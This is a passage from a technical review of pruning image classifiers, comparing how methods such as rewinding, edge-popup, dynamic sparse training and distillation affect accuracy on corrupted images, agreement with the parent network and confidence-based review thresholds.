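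CIFAR-10-C contains only certain kinds of damage, so a method could do well on it by luck. To check a wider range, Diffenderfer and colleagues added wave patterns to the test images. Any image can be written as a sum of such waves, from broad, slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to pixel-by-pixel flicker (high frequencies). For an image *X* and a wave pattern *U* with frequencies *i* and *j*, the altered image is

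$$X_{i,j} = X + r\,\varepsilon\,U_{i,j}$$

where *r* is +1 or −1 at random and ε sets the strength. They used strengths of 3, 4 and 6. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so a strength of 4 changes a typical pixel by 4/32, or 0.125, in each colour channel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is visible but doesn't hide the object.

A network's error rate can be measured for one wave at a time and plotted as a map, with low frequencies in the centre and high ones at the edges. Subtracting the unpruned network's map from a pruned network's map shows where pruning lowers the error and where it raises it. On Conv8, a small VGG-style network, with 80% of the weights removed, edge-popup and biprop lowered the error across nearly the whole map, by up to 50 percentage points. The rewinding methods gave mild to moderate improvements over much of it. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised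 the error at more frequencies than the other methods did, in some places by 10 percentage points.

The test makes it less likely that the ranking of methods is due to the choice of 15 corruptions. But some of the 50-point gap probably comes from the pruned networks' better training. The unpruned Conv8 trained for 100 passes with a constant learning rate and no weight decay (a common technique that keeps weights small), while the pruned versions trained longer, with a different optimizer, a falling learning rate and weight decay. The ResNet-18 maps are a fairer comparison because the unpruned network also had weight decay and a falling learning rate. Here too, networks pruned by the rewinding and selection methods did better than the unpruned network.

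### Does extra training explain the rewinding results?

Rewinding takes far more training than an ordinary network gets. If one training run takes *T* passes, the method rewinds to pass *r*, and it makes *n* cuts, the total is

$$(n+1)\,T - n\,r$$

With *T* = 160, *r* = 12 and *n* = 13, the total is 2,084 passes, compared with 160 for the unpruned network. Diffenderfer and colleagues noticed this problem. To test it, they took a ResNet-18 with 95% of its weights removed and turned fine-tuning into learning-rate rewinding one change at a time.

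| Version | Total passes | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one cut | 200 | 68.0% |
| Longer fine-tuning, one cut | about 308 | 70.9% |
| The same, with the learning rate restarted | 308 | 72.6% |
| Learning-rate rewinding, four cuts | 752 | at least 75% |
| Learning-rate rewinding, 13 cuts | 2,084 | 75.6% |

(The rewinding totals follow from the formula.)

They conclude that longer training and rewinding are not enough, and that the network needs several cuts. The table only partly supports this. Longer fine-tuning alone recovered 2.9 points, and going from one cut to four also more than doubled the training, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more cuts from the effect of more training. It also doesn't include an unpruned network trained for 752 or 2,084 passes with a restarting learning rate, and an engineer would need that comparison before attributing the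 gain to pruning.

Weight rewinding uses as many training passes as learning-rate rewinding, but it resets the surviving weights after every cut. The weights in the finished network have therefore had only about 160 passes of training, and the earlier rounds just determine which weights survive. At 90% sparsity, weight rewinding beat the unpruned network by 0.6 points on corrupted images, while learning-rate rewinding, which carries weights over from round to round, beat it by 2.4. We would expect this difference if extra training accounts for much of the larger gain. Ueno and colleagues found that corruption accuracy varied by 0.46 points between runs of an unpruned ResNet-18, which is not far from weight rewinding's 0.6-point lead.

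(There is one complication. The rewinding methods used the standard ResNet-18, while the unpruned baseline and the other methods used a variant that Diffenderfer's team had found to be more accurate. This probably makes the rewinding gains look slightly too small.)

Extra training is a weaker explanation for edge-popup and biprop. Both methods used 250 passes through the training data, about one and a half times as many as the unpruned ResNet-18, and used them all to choose which weights to keep rather than to adjust the weights.

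The gains may also depend on the training images. AugMix trains the network on randomly altered and blended versions of each picture, leaving out alterations that overlap with the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. It raised the unpruned ResNet-18 from 73.7% to 89.2% on corrupted images, a far larger gain than any pruning method gave. With AugMix, 90% pruned networks scored 87.9% with edge-popup and 87.1% with biprop, both below the unpruned network. Learning-rate rewinding still beat the unpruned network, but by only 0.6 points. So on this network, AugMix removes the advantage that selecting untrained weights had over the unpruned network.

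### The clash with the earlier loop

The prune-and-retrain loop of Liebenwein and colleagues is essentially learning-rate rewinding, and it lowered the pruning limit on corrupted images for most of the networks they tested. Diffenderfer and colleagues attribute this to the size of the networks. A ResNet20 is much smaller than a ResNet-18, despite the names, and their hypothesis predicts a robust pruned network only if the starting network is large enough.

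Small size may explain why ResNet20's limit fell, but not why the much larger VGG16's did. The difference in scoring probably explains the VGG16 result better. In the later study, learning-rate rewinding gained almost nothing on Gaussian noise, so its better average came from other corruptions. Noise did, however, pull down the averages of the separate limits that Liebenwein and colleagues set.

### Networks that are sparse from the start

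Dynamic sparse training avoids the extra-training problem. Wu and colleagues compared several versions of it with ordinary training. In most of the experiments, they replaced weak connections with new ones every few hundred training steps, starting with about a tenth of the network's connections at a time.

The versions differ mainly in how they add new connections. SET adds them at random, while RigL adds them where, judging by the gradient, a new weight would reduce the loss fastest. MEST keeps a few extra connections early on and removes them later. GraNet starts with more connections than it needs and replaces fewer than it deletes.

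Extra training can't explain these networks' gains in robustness, because they get no more training passes than ordinary networks and each pass takes less arithmetic. A ResNet34 with 40% of its weights missing needed about 60% of the full network's training computation in theory, though ordinary hardware can't exploit most of that saving. It still scored up to 0.9 points higher on CIFAR-100-C.

Dynamic sparse training also improved accuracy in other settings. On corrupted video clips, with 10% of the weights missing, one action-recognition network improved from 51.1% to between 52.7% and 53.6%, and another from 53.6% to between 55.0% and 56.3%. On ImageNet-3DCC, which adds fog, blur and poor light consistent with the depth of the scene, a ResNet50 rose from 43.6% to as much as 44.5%. Dynamic sparse training matched or beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of network and dataset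 that Wu and colleagues list.

Their finding that sparse networks rely less on fine detail comes from a test that removed frequencies from images, whereas Diffenderfer's test added them. Removing the high frequencies, which blurs a picture, hurt the sparse networks' accuracy less than the full ones', but the two did about equally well without the low frequencies.

The three sparse methods showed little or no benefit on ImageNetV2's newly collected, uncorrupted photographs, where they averaged between 71.6% and 72.1%, against 71.8% for ordinary training. As with AugMix, better training images also removed most of the advantage on corrupted data. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures, cut SET's lead on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 0.9 points to 0.2.

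### Moderate pruning after training

Mitra and colleagues pruned networks after training, which is closer to what most engineers do. They removed single weights from a VGG-19 and a ResNet-110, filters from a VGG-16 and a ResNet-110, and channels from a VGG-19 and a ResNet-164, at ratios from 10% to 70%, and ran each experiment three times. In five of the six cases, accuracy on corrupted images stayed level or improved at all five severities. The channel-pruned ResNet-164 began to lose accuracy at a pruning ratio of about 60%. They suggest that the information used to classify corrupted images is spread over many channels, so wide networks can lose some with less harm, but they didn't test this.

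Mitra and colleagues used almost the same recipe as the fine-tuning in Diffenderfer's comparison: 160 training passes, one round of pruning, then 40 passes at the lowest learning rate. They found that it preserves robustness, but they removed at most 70% of the weights. Diffenderfer's team found that it damages robustness, with the serious losses at 90% and 95%. At 80%, their ResNet-18 lost only 0.1 points of accuracy on corrupted images, so the two results don't really conflict.

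The filter-pruning ratios also make the pruning sound heavier than it was. In the ResNet-110, the 70% applies only to the first layer of each block in the first of three stages, so the whole network lost a much smaller share of its weights. In the VGG-16, six of the 13 convolutional layers were not pruned.

The pruned networks had 40 more passes of training than the originals. The extra training probably had little effect at such a low learning rate, but the reported improvements are small too. Giving an original the same 40 passes would have shown whether the improvements came from pruning or from the extra training. Without that comparison, the evidence that moderate pruning does little harm on average is stronger than the evidence that it helps.

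### Better on everything

Extra training is a more serious problem in Da Silva and colleagues' comparison. They took three networks trained on ImageNet (a ResNet-50, a VGG-19 and a MobileNetV2), adapted them to CIFAR-10, and compressed each in 15 ways using pruning, quantization, weight clustering (which makes groups of weights share one value) and combinations of these. Of the 45 compressed networks, 31 had a mean corruption error no higher than that of the uncompressed original.

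The original networks were trained for at most 30 passes through the data, or fewer if they stopped improving. Most of the compression techniques then trained the network again, and the combined techniques did so after each step. Pruning alone had the lowest average corruption error, 88.0 on a scale where 100 means parity with the original. Average accuracy on clean images rose from 85.2% to 88.2% over the same networks. If a little more training produced that three-point gain, the originals had not finished learning.

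The compressed ResNet-50 was the most robust network in the study, but it improved less on corrupted images than on clean ones. Its corruption error of 76.7 means about 23% fewer mistakes on corrupted images, while its rise from 88% to 92.7% accuracy on clean images means 39% fewer mistakes. The ResNet-50 may have started higher than 88%, because the originals' individual accuracies average 83.3%, not the 85.2% that the paper gives as their mean. If it started at 90%, it made 27% fewer mistakes on clean images, which is still a larger reduction than on corrupted ones.

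One technique, rounding the finished weights to 8-bit numbers, involved no retraining. Its average corruption error was 105.5 on CIFAR-10 and 109.0 on CIFAR-100, worse than the originals on both. Rounding differs from pruning, so this isn't a clean control, but it also suggests that the robustness gains come from retraining. The 31 of 45 result shows that compression plus more training often produces a better network than a briefly trained original, but it is poor evidence that removing weights makes a network more robust.

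### Lottery tickets that lose robustness

Lottery tickets are not necessarily robust. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, built tickets from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found lower corruption accuracy at every pruning ratio above 50%.

| Share of weights removed | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.62% | 65.71% |
| 50% | 94.63% | 65.87% |
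| 80% | 94.46% | 64.14% |
| 90% | 94.13% | 62.94% |
| 95% | 93.38% | 61.52% |

At a pruning ratio of 80%, the ticket lost 0.16 points of accuracy on clean images and 1.57 on corrupted ones, so it would pass a test that allows a half-point drop in clean accuracy and still be noticeably worse in bad conditions. A WideResNet-28-2 pruned at the same ratio lost 1.2 points on clean images and 3.5 on corrupted ones.

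The tickets differ from Diffenderfer's in two ways:

| | Weight rewinding (Diffenderfer and colleagues) | Tickets (Kim) |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts needed to remove 95% | 13 | 1 |
| Survivors return to | Their values after about 12 passes | Their original random values |
| Change in corruption accuracy at 80% | +0.7 points | −1.6 points |
| Change in corruption accuracy at 95% | +0.6 points | −4.2 points |

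Either difference could matter. Diffenderfer's team found that weight rewinding also needed several rounds of pruning to reach its full robustness at 95% sparsity, which suggests that a single round picks a worse set of weights. But extra rounds alone didn't close the gap in Kim's second experiment, at 80% sparsity. On corrupted images, the ticket pruned in several rounds fell 1.0 point short of the unpruned network, compared with 1.15 points for the ticket pruned in one.

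In the same experiment, returning a ticket's weights to their original random values barely improved corruption accuracy over giving the same connections fresh random values. Kim measured 71.3% with the original values, 71.2% with fresh ones, and 72.4% for the unpruned network. These figures are higher throughout because the experiment scored corruption differently. Diffenderfer's tickets may have done better because their weights were rewound to values from 12 passes into training, which already contain some of what the network has learned. None of these studies tested this by changing only the rewinding point.

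At moderate pruning ratios, the studies agree more than their titles suggest. Kim's 50% ticket, Mitra's weight-pruned networks up to 70%, Wu's sparse networks at 40% and Diffenderfer's fine-tuned ResNet-18 at 80% all either lost no more than about 0.2 points of average corruption accuracy or improved it. The choice of method matters most at higher ratios, where pruning also saves the most memory.

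### A more robust network is also a changed one

The methods differ in how much of a trained parent they keep.

| Method | What the pruned network inherits |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The parent's final weights, followed by brief, gentle training |
| Learning-rate rewinding | The parent's final weights, followed by a full training run after every cut |
| Weight rewinding | The choice of which weights to keep, and their values from early in training |
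| Gradual pruning | Nothing from a finished parent, because pruning happens during the only training run |
| Edge-popup, biprop, dynamic sparse training | Nothing, because no trained parent exists |

Fine-tuning preserves the most of the original network, and it did worst on corrupted images at high pruning ratios. The methods that did better mostly train or find a new network instead of preserving an old one. Diffenderfer and colleagues didn't measure how often their pruned networks agree with an unpruned one, so we can only bound the disagreement from the accuracies. An unpruned network that scores 73.7% on corrupted images and a pruned one that scores 76.1% must give different labels on at least 2.4% of them, and could do so on as many as 50.2%. If they differ on exactly 2.4%, every change corrects a mistake, but if they differ on more, some changes introduce new mistakes or replace one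 wrong label with another.

Even on clean images, the share of predictions that change can be much larger than the difference in accuracy. In Kim's second experiment, the 80% ticket was 0.14 points less accurate than the unpruned network but disagreed with it on 4.8% of the test images.

Diffenderfer and colleagues support their hypothesis by citing a theorem that a large enough random network very probably contains a subnetwork whose outputs stay within a chosen distance of any given trained network's. Such a subnetwork would share its parent's robustness and mistakes. But the random network has to be twice as deep as the parent and much wider, and edge-popup and biprop search for weights that produce correct labels rather than weights that reproduce the parent's outputs. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the subnetworks they find will be robust or faithful to the parent.

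Their most robust system is also the least like a copy, since it combines six pruned networks and has no single parent whose answers it could match. Three of the networks were trained with AugMix and three on images with added Gaussian noise. For each batch of 100 images, the system compares the frequencies in the images with those in the two training sets and uses the three networks whose training images are more similar. It scored 92.75% on CIFAR-10-C, a record at the time, and takes up 54 megabytes, a little over half the memory of the previous best. Gaussian noise is also one of the 15 test corruptions, so part of the score comes from training on a corruption used in the test.

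For a new product, it hardly matters whether a pruned network makes the same mistakes as its parent, and learning-rate rewinding is a better choice than one-cut fine-tuning at 90% or 95% sparsity. It matters a great deal to a drone operator who has flown the parent for a year and knows that it confuses wet roads with rivers. A pruned network that is two points more accurate in fog may have stopped making that mistake and started making another, which the operator could not have learned about from flying the parent.

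## Retraining and selection methods that keep the parent's behaviour

Ordinary retraining uses clean images and their correct labels, so it doesn't prepare a pruned network for corruptions such as fog or keep its answers close to its parent's. Engineers can add corrupted images to the retraining data, or train the network to match the parent's outputs instead of the labels. They can also choose more carefully what to prune, so that retraining has less damage to repair.

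### Training on corrupted images

Liebenwein and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with corruptions mixed into the training images. Each time they drew an image, they chose at random among eight corruptions, applied at severity 3, and no corruption. They did this when training the parent and in every round of retraining. They kept seven other corruptions and the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1 for testing.

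| Group | Used in training | Held out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Impulse, shot | Gaussian |
| Blur | Motion, zoom | Defocus, frosted glass |
| Weather | Snow | Brightness, fog, frost |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation | JPEG compression |

The next table gives the prune potential, which is the largest prune ratio at which error stays within half a point of the parent's. In each cell, the first figure is from the earlier experiments, which trained on clean images, and the second is from training with corruptions.

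| Network | Weights: average | Weights: worst case | Filters: average | Filters: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 66.7 → 84.7% | 0 → 72.6% | 55.3 → 34.4% | 0 → 7.1% |
| ResNet56 | 82.3 → 91.3% | 4.6 → 87.8% | 64.8 → 77.1% | 0 → 67.3% |
| ResNet110 | 77.9 → 93.2% | 0 → 88.7% | 68.5 → 81.7% | 0 → 74.9% |
| VGG16 | 80.9 → 97.0% | 0 → 96.8% | 66.3 → 41.5% | 0 → 0% |
| DenseNet22 | 76.0 → 72.7% | 24.9 → 51.8% | 58.2 → 20.0% | 9.6 → 6.6% |
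| WRN16-8 | 95.7 → 97.0% | 90.0 → 96.8% | 75.7 → 64.8% | 36.6 → 24.4% |

With weight thresholding, the worst case improved for every network, and the average improved for all but DenseNet22. The extra excess error also almost stopped rising as the prune ratio increased, except in small networks such as ResNet20. Filter thresholding did much worse, and its average fell for four of the six networks.

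The before-and-after figures can't be compared directly because the test set changed. Noise caused most of the damage in the earlier experiments, and two of the three standard noise corruptions are now in the training set. If the ResNet20 trained on clean images had a limit of 0% on all three kinds of noise and 84.9% on everything else, its average would be 67.9% on the 15 standard corruptions but 72.8% on the seven held-out ones, with no change to the network. The worst-case comparison is more convincing, because Gaussian noise is still in the test set and would have kept that network's worst case at 0%.

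The parent had also trained on corrupted images, so it was probably much more accurate on them, and the pruned network had to come within half a point of that higher accuracy. A filter-pruned VGG16 with a limit of 41.5% could therefore be more accurate on noisy images than one that trained only on clean images and had a limit of 66.3%.

The VGG16 probably failed because filter thresholding removes the same share of filters from every layer. PFP, which decides how much to remove from each layer, gave the same network an average limit of 79.8% and a worst case of 63.9%. Unfamiliar corruptions don't explain the failure, because the limit under filter thresholding was also 0% on at least one kind of image that the network had trained on.

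Liebenwein and colleagues see the corrupted images as explicit regularization, which the engineer adds on purpose. In their view, it can replace the implicit regularization that pruning weakens, but only for the kinds of damage the engineer included.

They also warn that the result may not extend to unfamiliar shifts. Their training and test corruptions come from the same groups, so a network tested on Gaussian noise had already trained on impulse and shot noise. They expect larger losses on corruptions that differ more from the training ones. A stricter experiment would leave a whole group out of training, for example by training on blur, weather and digital corruptions and testing on noise.

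Retraining on corrupted images can bring a pruned network's accuracy on foggy images up to its parent's, but it doesn't make the two networks give the same predictions.

### Removing channels and correcting the next layer

Chee and colleagues designed their compression method to keep the parent's individual answers. It looks for channels whose output the remaining channels can reproduce, and it adjusts the next layer to make up for their loss:

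1. Pass some unlabelled images through the network (1,000 for CIFAR-10, 5,000 for ImageNet) and record one layer's activations in a table *A*, with a column for each channel.
2. Pick the column with the largest values. Subtract from every other column the part that the chosen one can predict, then pick the largest remainder, and continue until the remainders are small.
3. Write all the columns as weighted sums of the chosen ones, *A* ≈ *A*ₖ*T*, where *A*ₖ contains the chosen columns and *T* the weights of the sums.
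4. Delete the other channels and multiply the next layer's weights by *T*.

Mathematicians call the factorization in step 3 an interpolative decomposition. Suppose a layer has three units with activations *a*, *b* and *c*, and *c* = *a* + 0.5*b* on all the sample images. A unit in the next layer computes *a* + 2*b* + 4*c*. Deleting the third unit would remove the 4*c* term, but 4*c* equals 4*a* + 2*b*, so the next unit can compute 5*a* + 4*b* instead and get the same total.

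Pruning by weight size misses this kind of redundancy, because two units that do the same job can both have large weights. In a small synthetic task, Chee and colleagues cut a layer from 5,000 units to 12 and the test loss stayed at 0.0378. Keeping the 12 units with the largest weights instead raised the loss to 0.33.

For a deep network, the method repeatedly estimates how much error a small cut would cause in each layer, divides that by the arithmetic the cut would save, and cuts the layer with the lowest ratio. On the CIFAR-10 VGG16 described earlier, at half the original arithmetic and after 60 gentle passes of retraining, the pruned network disagreed with its parent on 2.7% of test images, compared with 6.8% for pruning by weight size. Its accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

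On ImageNet, they combined their method with LRank, which replaces a layer's weights with the product of two smaller tables.

| Method (VGG16) | Arithmetic removed | Retraining passes | Accuracy | Agreement with parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolative + LRank | 43% | 0 | 68.8% | 85.7% |
| Interpolative + LRank | 43% | 10 | 70.5% | 90.9% |
| LRank alone | 43% | 10 | 70.3% | 90.4% |
| AMC | 48% | 120 | 70.5% | 76.0% |

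The combined method with 10 passes and AMC are equally accurate, but AMC changes more than twice as many answers. On ImageNet, LRank alone does nearly as well as the combination, so most of the benefit there doesn't come from the interpolative step. Brief retraining at a very low learning rate may matter as much as the choice of channels. Ordinary pruning also benefits from showing the images in the same order as in the parent's training, a simple change that raised the agreement of the VGG16 pruned by weight size from 93.2% to 94.0%.

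Chee and colleagues left one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes out of the pruning images, which was the closest they came to testing on corrupted images. At half the arithmetic and without retraining, their VGG16 lost only a few percentage points of accuracy on the missing class. Pruning by weight size lost almost all of it, and retraining on the other nine classes didn't bring it back. That failure is unsurprising, because the tenth class was never the right answer for any of the retraining images. The result for their own method is more encouraging, because it shows that the correction can carry over to images that weren't used to compute it. But those images were clean photographs, and the missing class shares many edges and textures with the other nine.

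### What a guarantee from sample images covers

Chee and colleagues also prove a bound for a network with one hidden layer. Let *R*₀ be the parent's average squared error, *R*ₚ the pruned network's, and *R*_d the average squared difference between their outputs. Then

$$\sqrt{R_p} \le \sqrt{R_0} + \sqrt{R_d}$$

With enough sample images, *R*_d is small if the chosen units reproduce the others well on those images. The proof assumes that the samples and the later inputs come from the same distribution, and the paper lists this as a limitation. (The bound on *R*_d also grows with the size of the layer and shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. The researchers think it is loose, and with 1,000 images it is unlikely to give a useful number for a real network.)

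The three-unit example shows why the distribution matters. The rule *c* = *a* + 0.5*b* holds on the sample images but may fail on others. Suppose that on a foggy image *a* is 1, *b* is 2 and *c* is 0.5 instead of the expected 2. The parent computes 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, while the pruned network computes 5 + 8 = 13. Measurements on clean images could not reveal this error, because it is zero there.

If every kind of input is at most *k* times as common in use as it was in the sampled distribution, the average squared difference can be at most *k* times as large. For example, doubling the share of night scenes can at most double that average. But if the sampled distribution contained no fog, no value of *k* is large enough, so the guarantee doesn't cover fog. The guarantees for SiPP and PFP have the same limit.

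One remedy is to add foggy images to the sample. If they make up half of it, the average squared difference on foggy images can be at most twice the average over the whole sample. Chee and colleagues' method needs no labels, so an engineer could use raw footage from the street. This would protect against the weather in the footage, but not against problems the footage doesn't show, such as a cracked lens.

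### Distillation from the parent

Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the scores of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to train a small network from a large one, but the student can also be a pruned network and the teacher its parent. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, for instance, uses it to pass on a parent's resistance to attacks (2022). The usual loss is

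$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\tau}_{\text{parent}}(x)\,\|\,p^{\tau}_{\text{pruned}}(x)\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards predicting the correct labels. KL measures how far one list of scores is from another and is zero when they are identical. The temperature τ divides the networks' raw outputs before softmax, and a higher value gives more weight to the classes the parent scores low. The weight λ sets the balance between the label term and the KL term. At λ = 1 the correct labels drop out, so the network can train on any image the parent can score.

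In *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression*, Joseph, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020) retrained pruned networks to match the parent's raw outputs. Their baseline already combined a loss on the correct labels with an ordinary distillation term.

| Network and test set | Parent's accuracy | Retraining | Accuracy | Flips | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | Baseline | 67.0% | 1,903 | 639 |
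| | | Match raw outputs | 68.9% | 465 | 113 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.0% | Baseline | 76.4% | 4,491 | 1,185 |
| | | Match raw outputs | 76.1% | 1,890 | 500 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | Baseline | 91.7% | 589 | 323 |
| | | Match raw outputs | 91.7% | 572 | 311 |
| ResNeXt-164, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | Baseline | 93.7% | 472 | 276 |
| | | Match raw outputs | 92.9% | 576 | 373 |

The best reported result is for the CIFAR-100 network, which had about a quarter as many flips and less than a fifth as many harmful ones. The ImageNet result is more informative because the two versions are about equally accurate, yet one has less than half as many flips as the other. On CIFAR-10, the method did little for one network and made another worse. Adding the correct labels back to the loss reduced flips for all six CIFAR-10 networks but increased them on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so an engineer would have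 to try the loss with and without the labels.

Distillation often fails to produce a close copy, even when the student could match its teacher exactly by learning the same weights. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained a ResNet-20 to imitate another ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. After 300 passes through the training images, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of them, and after 5,000 passes on 83%.

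Stanton and colleagues found that a student's starting weights mattered most. They started students from blends of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the blend or less, the student settled on a different solution and often disagreed with the teacher. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. This favours pruning, because a pruned network starts from its parent's final weights, although deleting 90% of them may move it too far away. Starting from the teacher's original random weights didn't help, which suggests that lottery tickets reset to those values have no such advantage.

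### Distillation on shifted inputs

There is little evidence that distilling on foggy images makes a pruned network match its parent's predictions in fog. When Stanton and colleagues added noise or unrelated images to the distillation data, students agreed with their teachers less often on ordinary test images. They didn't measure agreement on noisy images, where the extra data would be most likely to help. They did find that it is harder for a student to match its teacher on varied images. When they combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only about 60% of the altered training images.

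Accuracy under a shift is better documented than agreement with the parent. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) concludes that distillation can shrink a model while keeping comparable robustness. Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, compared distillation with filter pruning. They used photographs of office objects from three sources (Amazon product pages, a webcam and a good digital camera), training on one source and testing on the other two. An ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 68.8% on the sources it wasn't trained on, and distilled networks of the same size generally did better. A ResNet-18 pruned to 4.5 million weights, about 40% of its original size, averaged 66.2%. Larger networks pruned to 4.5 million weights scored only 20% to 30%.

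However, the comparison gives distillation an advantage, because the distilled networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, whereas Shen and colleagues describe the pruned networks as retrained from scratch, on fewer than 3,000 photographs. This difference could explain much of the gap. The distilled networks were also ordinary small networks, not pruned copies of their teachers, so the experiment doesn't show what distillation would do for a pruned network that keeps its parent's weights.

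### Choosing connections by how stable the answers are

Sharpness-aware minimization searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. Such a "flat" solution should in principle survive pruning better, since pruning shifts the weights a lot. Ueno and colleagues' method, which lost little accuracy on CIFAR-10-C even at 90% pruning, is of this type.

He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, add noise to the mask instead of the weights. They first train the full network on clean and altered images, then freeze its weights and give each one a mask value between 0 and 1. While adjusting these values, they add random noise to them and penalise the network if two noisy versions of the mask give different scores. A second penalty applies when altering an image changes the scores too much relative to the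 margin, because the label can't change if every score changes by less than half the margin. A third penalty applies when rounding the mask values to 0 or 1 changes the scores. Finally, they delete the weights with the lowest mask values and retrain the rest.

He and Chen score each network by certified accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which they estimate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a random alteration changes the label. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, with 20,000 altered images added to the training set:

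| Network | Share of weights removed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0% | 93.3% | 86% |
| Their method | 50% | 92.7% | 82% |
| Smallest weights removed | 50% | 86.6% | 56% |
| Their method | 70% | 91.8% | 67% |
| Smallest weights removed | 70% | 84.6% | 46% |

In He and Chen's comparison, the method clearly beats the other ways of pruning single weights, but not the unpruned network trained on the same images. The test is also much narrower than the name CIFAR-10-C suggests, because it uses only fog, at severity 2 or weaker, and the altered training images had the same fog. He and Chen certified only 100 images, so the 4-point gap at 50% could be due to chance, but the 19-point gap at 70% is very unlikely to be.

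The rival methods also look weak. Removing the smallest half of the weights lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points, whereas Diffenderfer and colleagues removed 80% from a ResNet-18 in the same way and lost only half a point. Better retraining might have closed much of the gap. When He and Chen removed whole channels instead of single weights, their lead in certified accuracy over the best existing method shrank to 3 points. Ueno and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for sharpness-based pruning because it covers many corruptions rather than just fog.

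### A faithful copy repeats the parent's mistakes

A network that always agrees with its parent can't correct any of its parent's mistakes.

Joseph and colleagues' ImageNet results show this tradeoff on clean images. The baseline made 1,185 harmful flips but was slightly more accurate than its parent, so it must also have corrected about 1,355 of the parent's mistakes. Matching the parent's raw outputs cut the harmful flips to 500 and the corrections to about 560. Stanton and colleagues saw the same tradeoff when they trained one ResNet-56 to imitate another. As they enlarged the distillation set, the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate. When the teacher was a group of three networks, and therefore more accurate than any single student, closer imitation slightly improved the student's accuracy.

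Corruption makes the problem worse because the parent makes more mistakes for the pruned network to copy. If the parent misclassifies wet roads as rivers, distilling on unlabelled footage of wet roads trains the pruned network to do the same.

Some newer methods copy the teacher selectively. *REDistill* (Neumann, 2026) reduces the influence of training examples on which the teacher's predictions seem unreliable. *Robustness-Reinforced Knowledge Distillation with Correlation Distance and Network Pruning* (2023) blends the teacher's scores with those of a pruned version of the teacher. The two sets of scores tend to differ on hard images, so blending them makes the student rely less on the teacher where it is likely to be wrong. By design, both methods give up some agreement with the teacher, which may not suit an operator who depends on knowing how the parent behaves.

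An engineer with labelled images of wet roads can do better by correcting the parent first and then copying it. The operator can learn how the corrected parent behaves before anyone prunes it, and the pruned network inherits fewer mistakes.

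## Confidence scores and review thresholds after pruning

Many systems act on a classifier's answer only if its confidence, meaning its highest class score, reaches a fixed review threshold. Amazon's content moderation service can send doubtful pictures to a person. Astronomers searching for radio bursts with the Very Long Baseline Array, a network of telescopes, kept their classifier's low-confidence candidates for review. Low confidence is also a common signal that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers choose the threshold from the parent's scores, so when a pruned network replaces the parent, the system keeps a threshold that was not based on the pruned network's scores.

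Here are three images and a review threshold of 0.90. Both networks give the same three labels, and the third is wrong.

| Image | Label from both networks | Parent's confidence | Pruned network's confidence | Parent's decision | Pruned network's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in clear weather | truck | 0.97 | 0.95 | automatic | automatic |
| Ship in dry dock | ship | 0.92 | 0.87 | automatic | review |
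| Dog in fog | cat | 0.85 | 0.92 | review | automatic |

The pruned network agrees with its parent on every image, accuracy is unchanged, and one image in three still goes to a person for review. But the person now reviews a correct answer, so the system acts on the wrong answer without review.

### Why label agreement gives no guarantee

Kim proved that this can happen to any share of the inputs. Write *c*<sub>f</sub>(*x*) for the parent's confidence on input *x*, *c*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) for the pruned network's, and τ for the threshold. An input goes to review when the confidence is below τ. For every share α from 0 to 1, there is a network *g* that gives the parent's label on every input and still has

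$$\Pr_x\big[\,c_f(x) \text{ and } c_g(x) \text{ fall on different sides of } \tau\,\big] = \alpha$$

The proof constructs such a network. For any chosen share α of the inputs, the network's confidence is on the opposite side of τ from the parent's, and for the rest it is on the same side. The network always assigns that confidence to the parent's label and splits the remaining probability equally among the other classes. With ten classes, the parent's label stays on top as long as its score is above 0.10, so the confidence can fall well below a threshold of 0.90 without changing the label.

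Pruning is unlikely to produce a network this contrived, but the theorem shows that even when every label in a test matches the parent's, any number of review decisions may have changed.

A limit needs information about the scores. For any distance ε, Kim shows that

$$\Pr[\text{decision changes}] \;\le\; \Pr\big[\,|c_f(x)-\tau| \le \varepsilon\,\big] + \Pr\big[\,|c_g(x)-c_f(x)| > \varepsilon\,\big]$$

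Pruning can change a review decision only if the parent's confidence was close to the threshold or pruning changed the confidence by a large amount. For example, if 3% of inputs have a parent confidence within 0.02 of the threshold, and pruning changes the confidence by more than 0.02 on 6% of inputs, then at most 9% of decisions can change.

An engineer with both networks can count the changed decisions directly, without labels, so the bound is more useful for finding out why they changed. If the first term is large, too many scores are close to the threshold, and a different threshold might be more stable. If the second term is large, retraining has probably moved the network too far from its parent.

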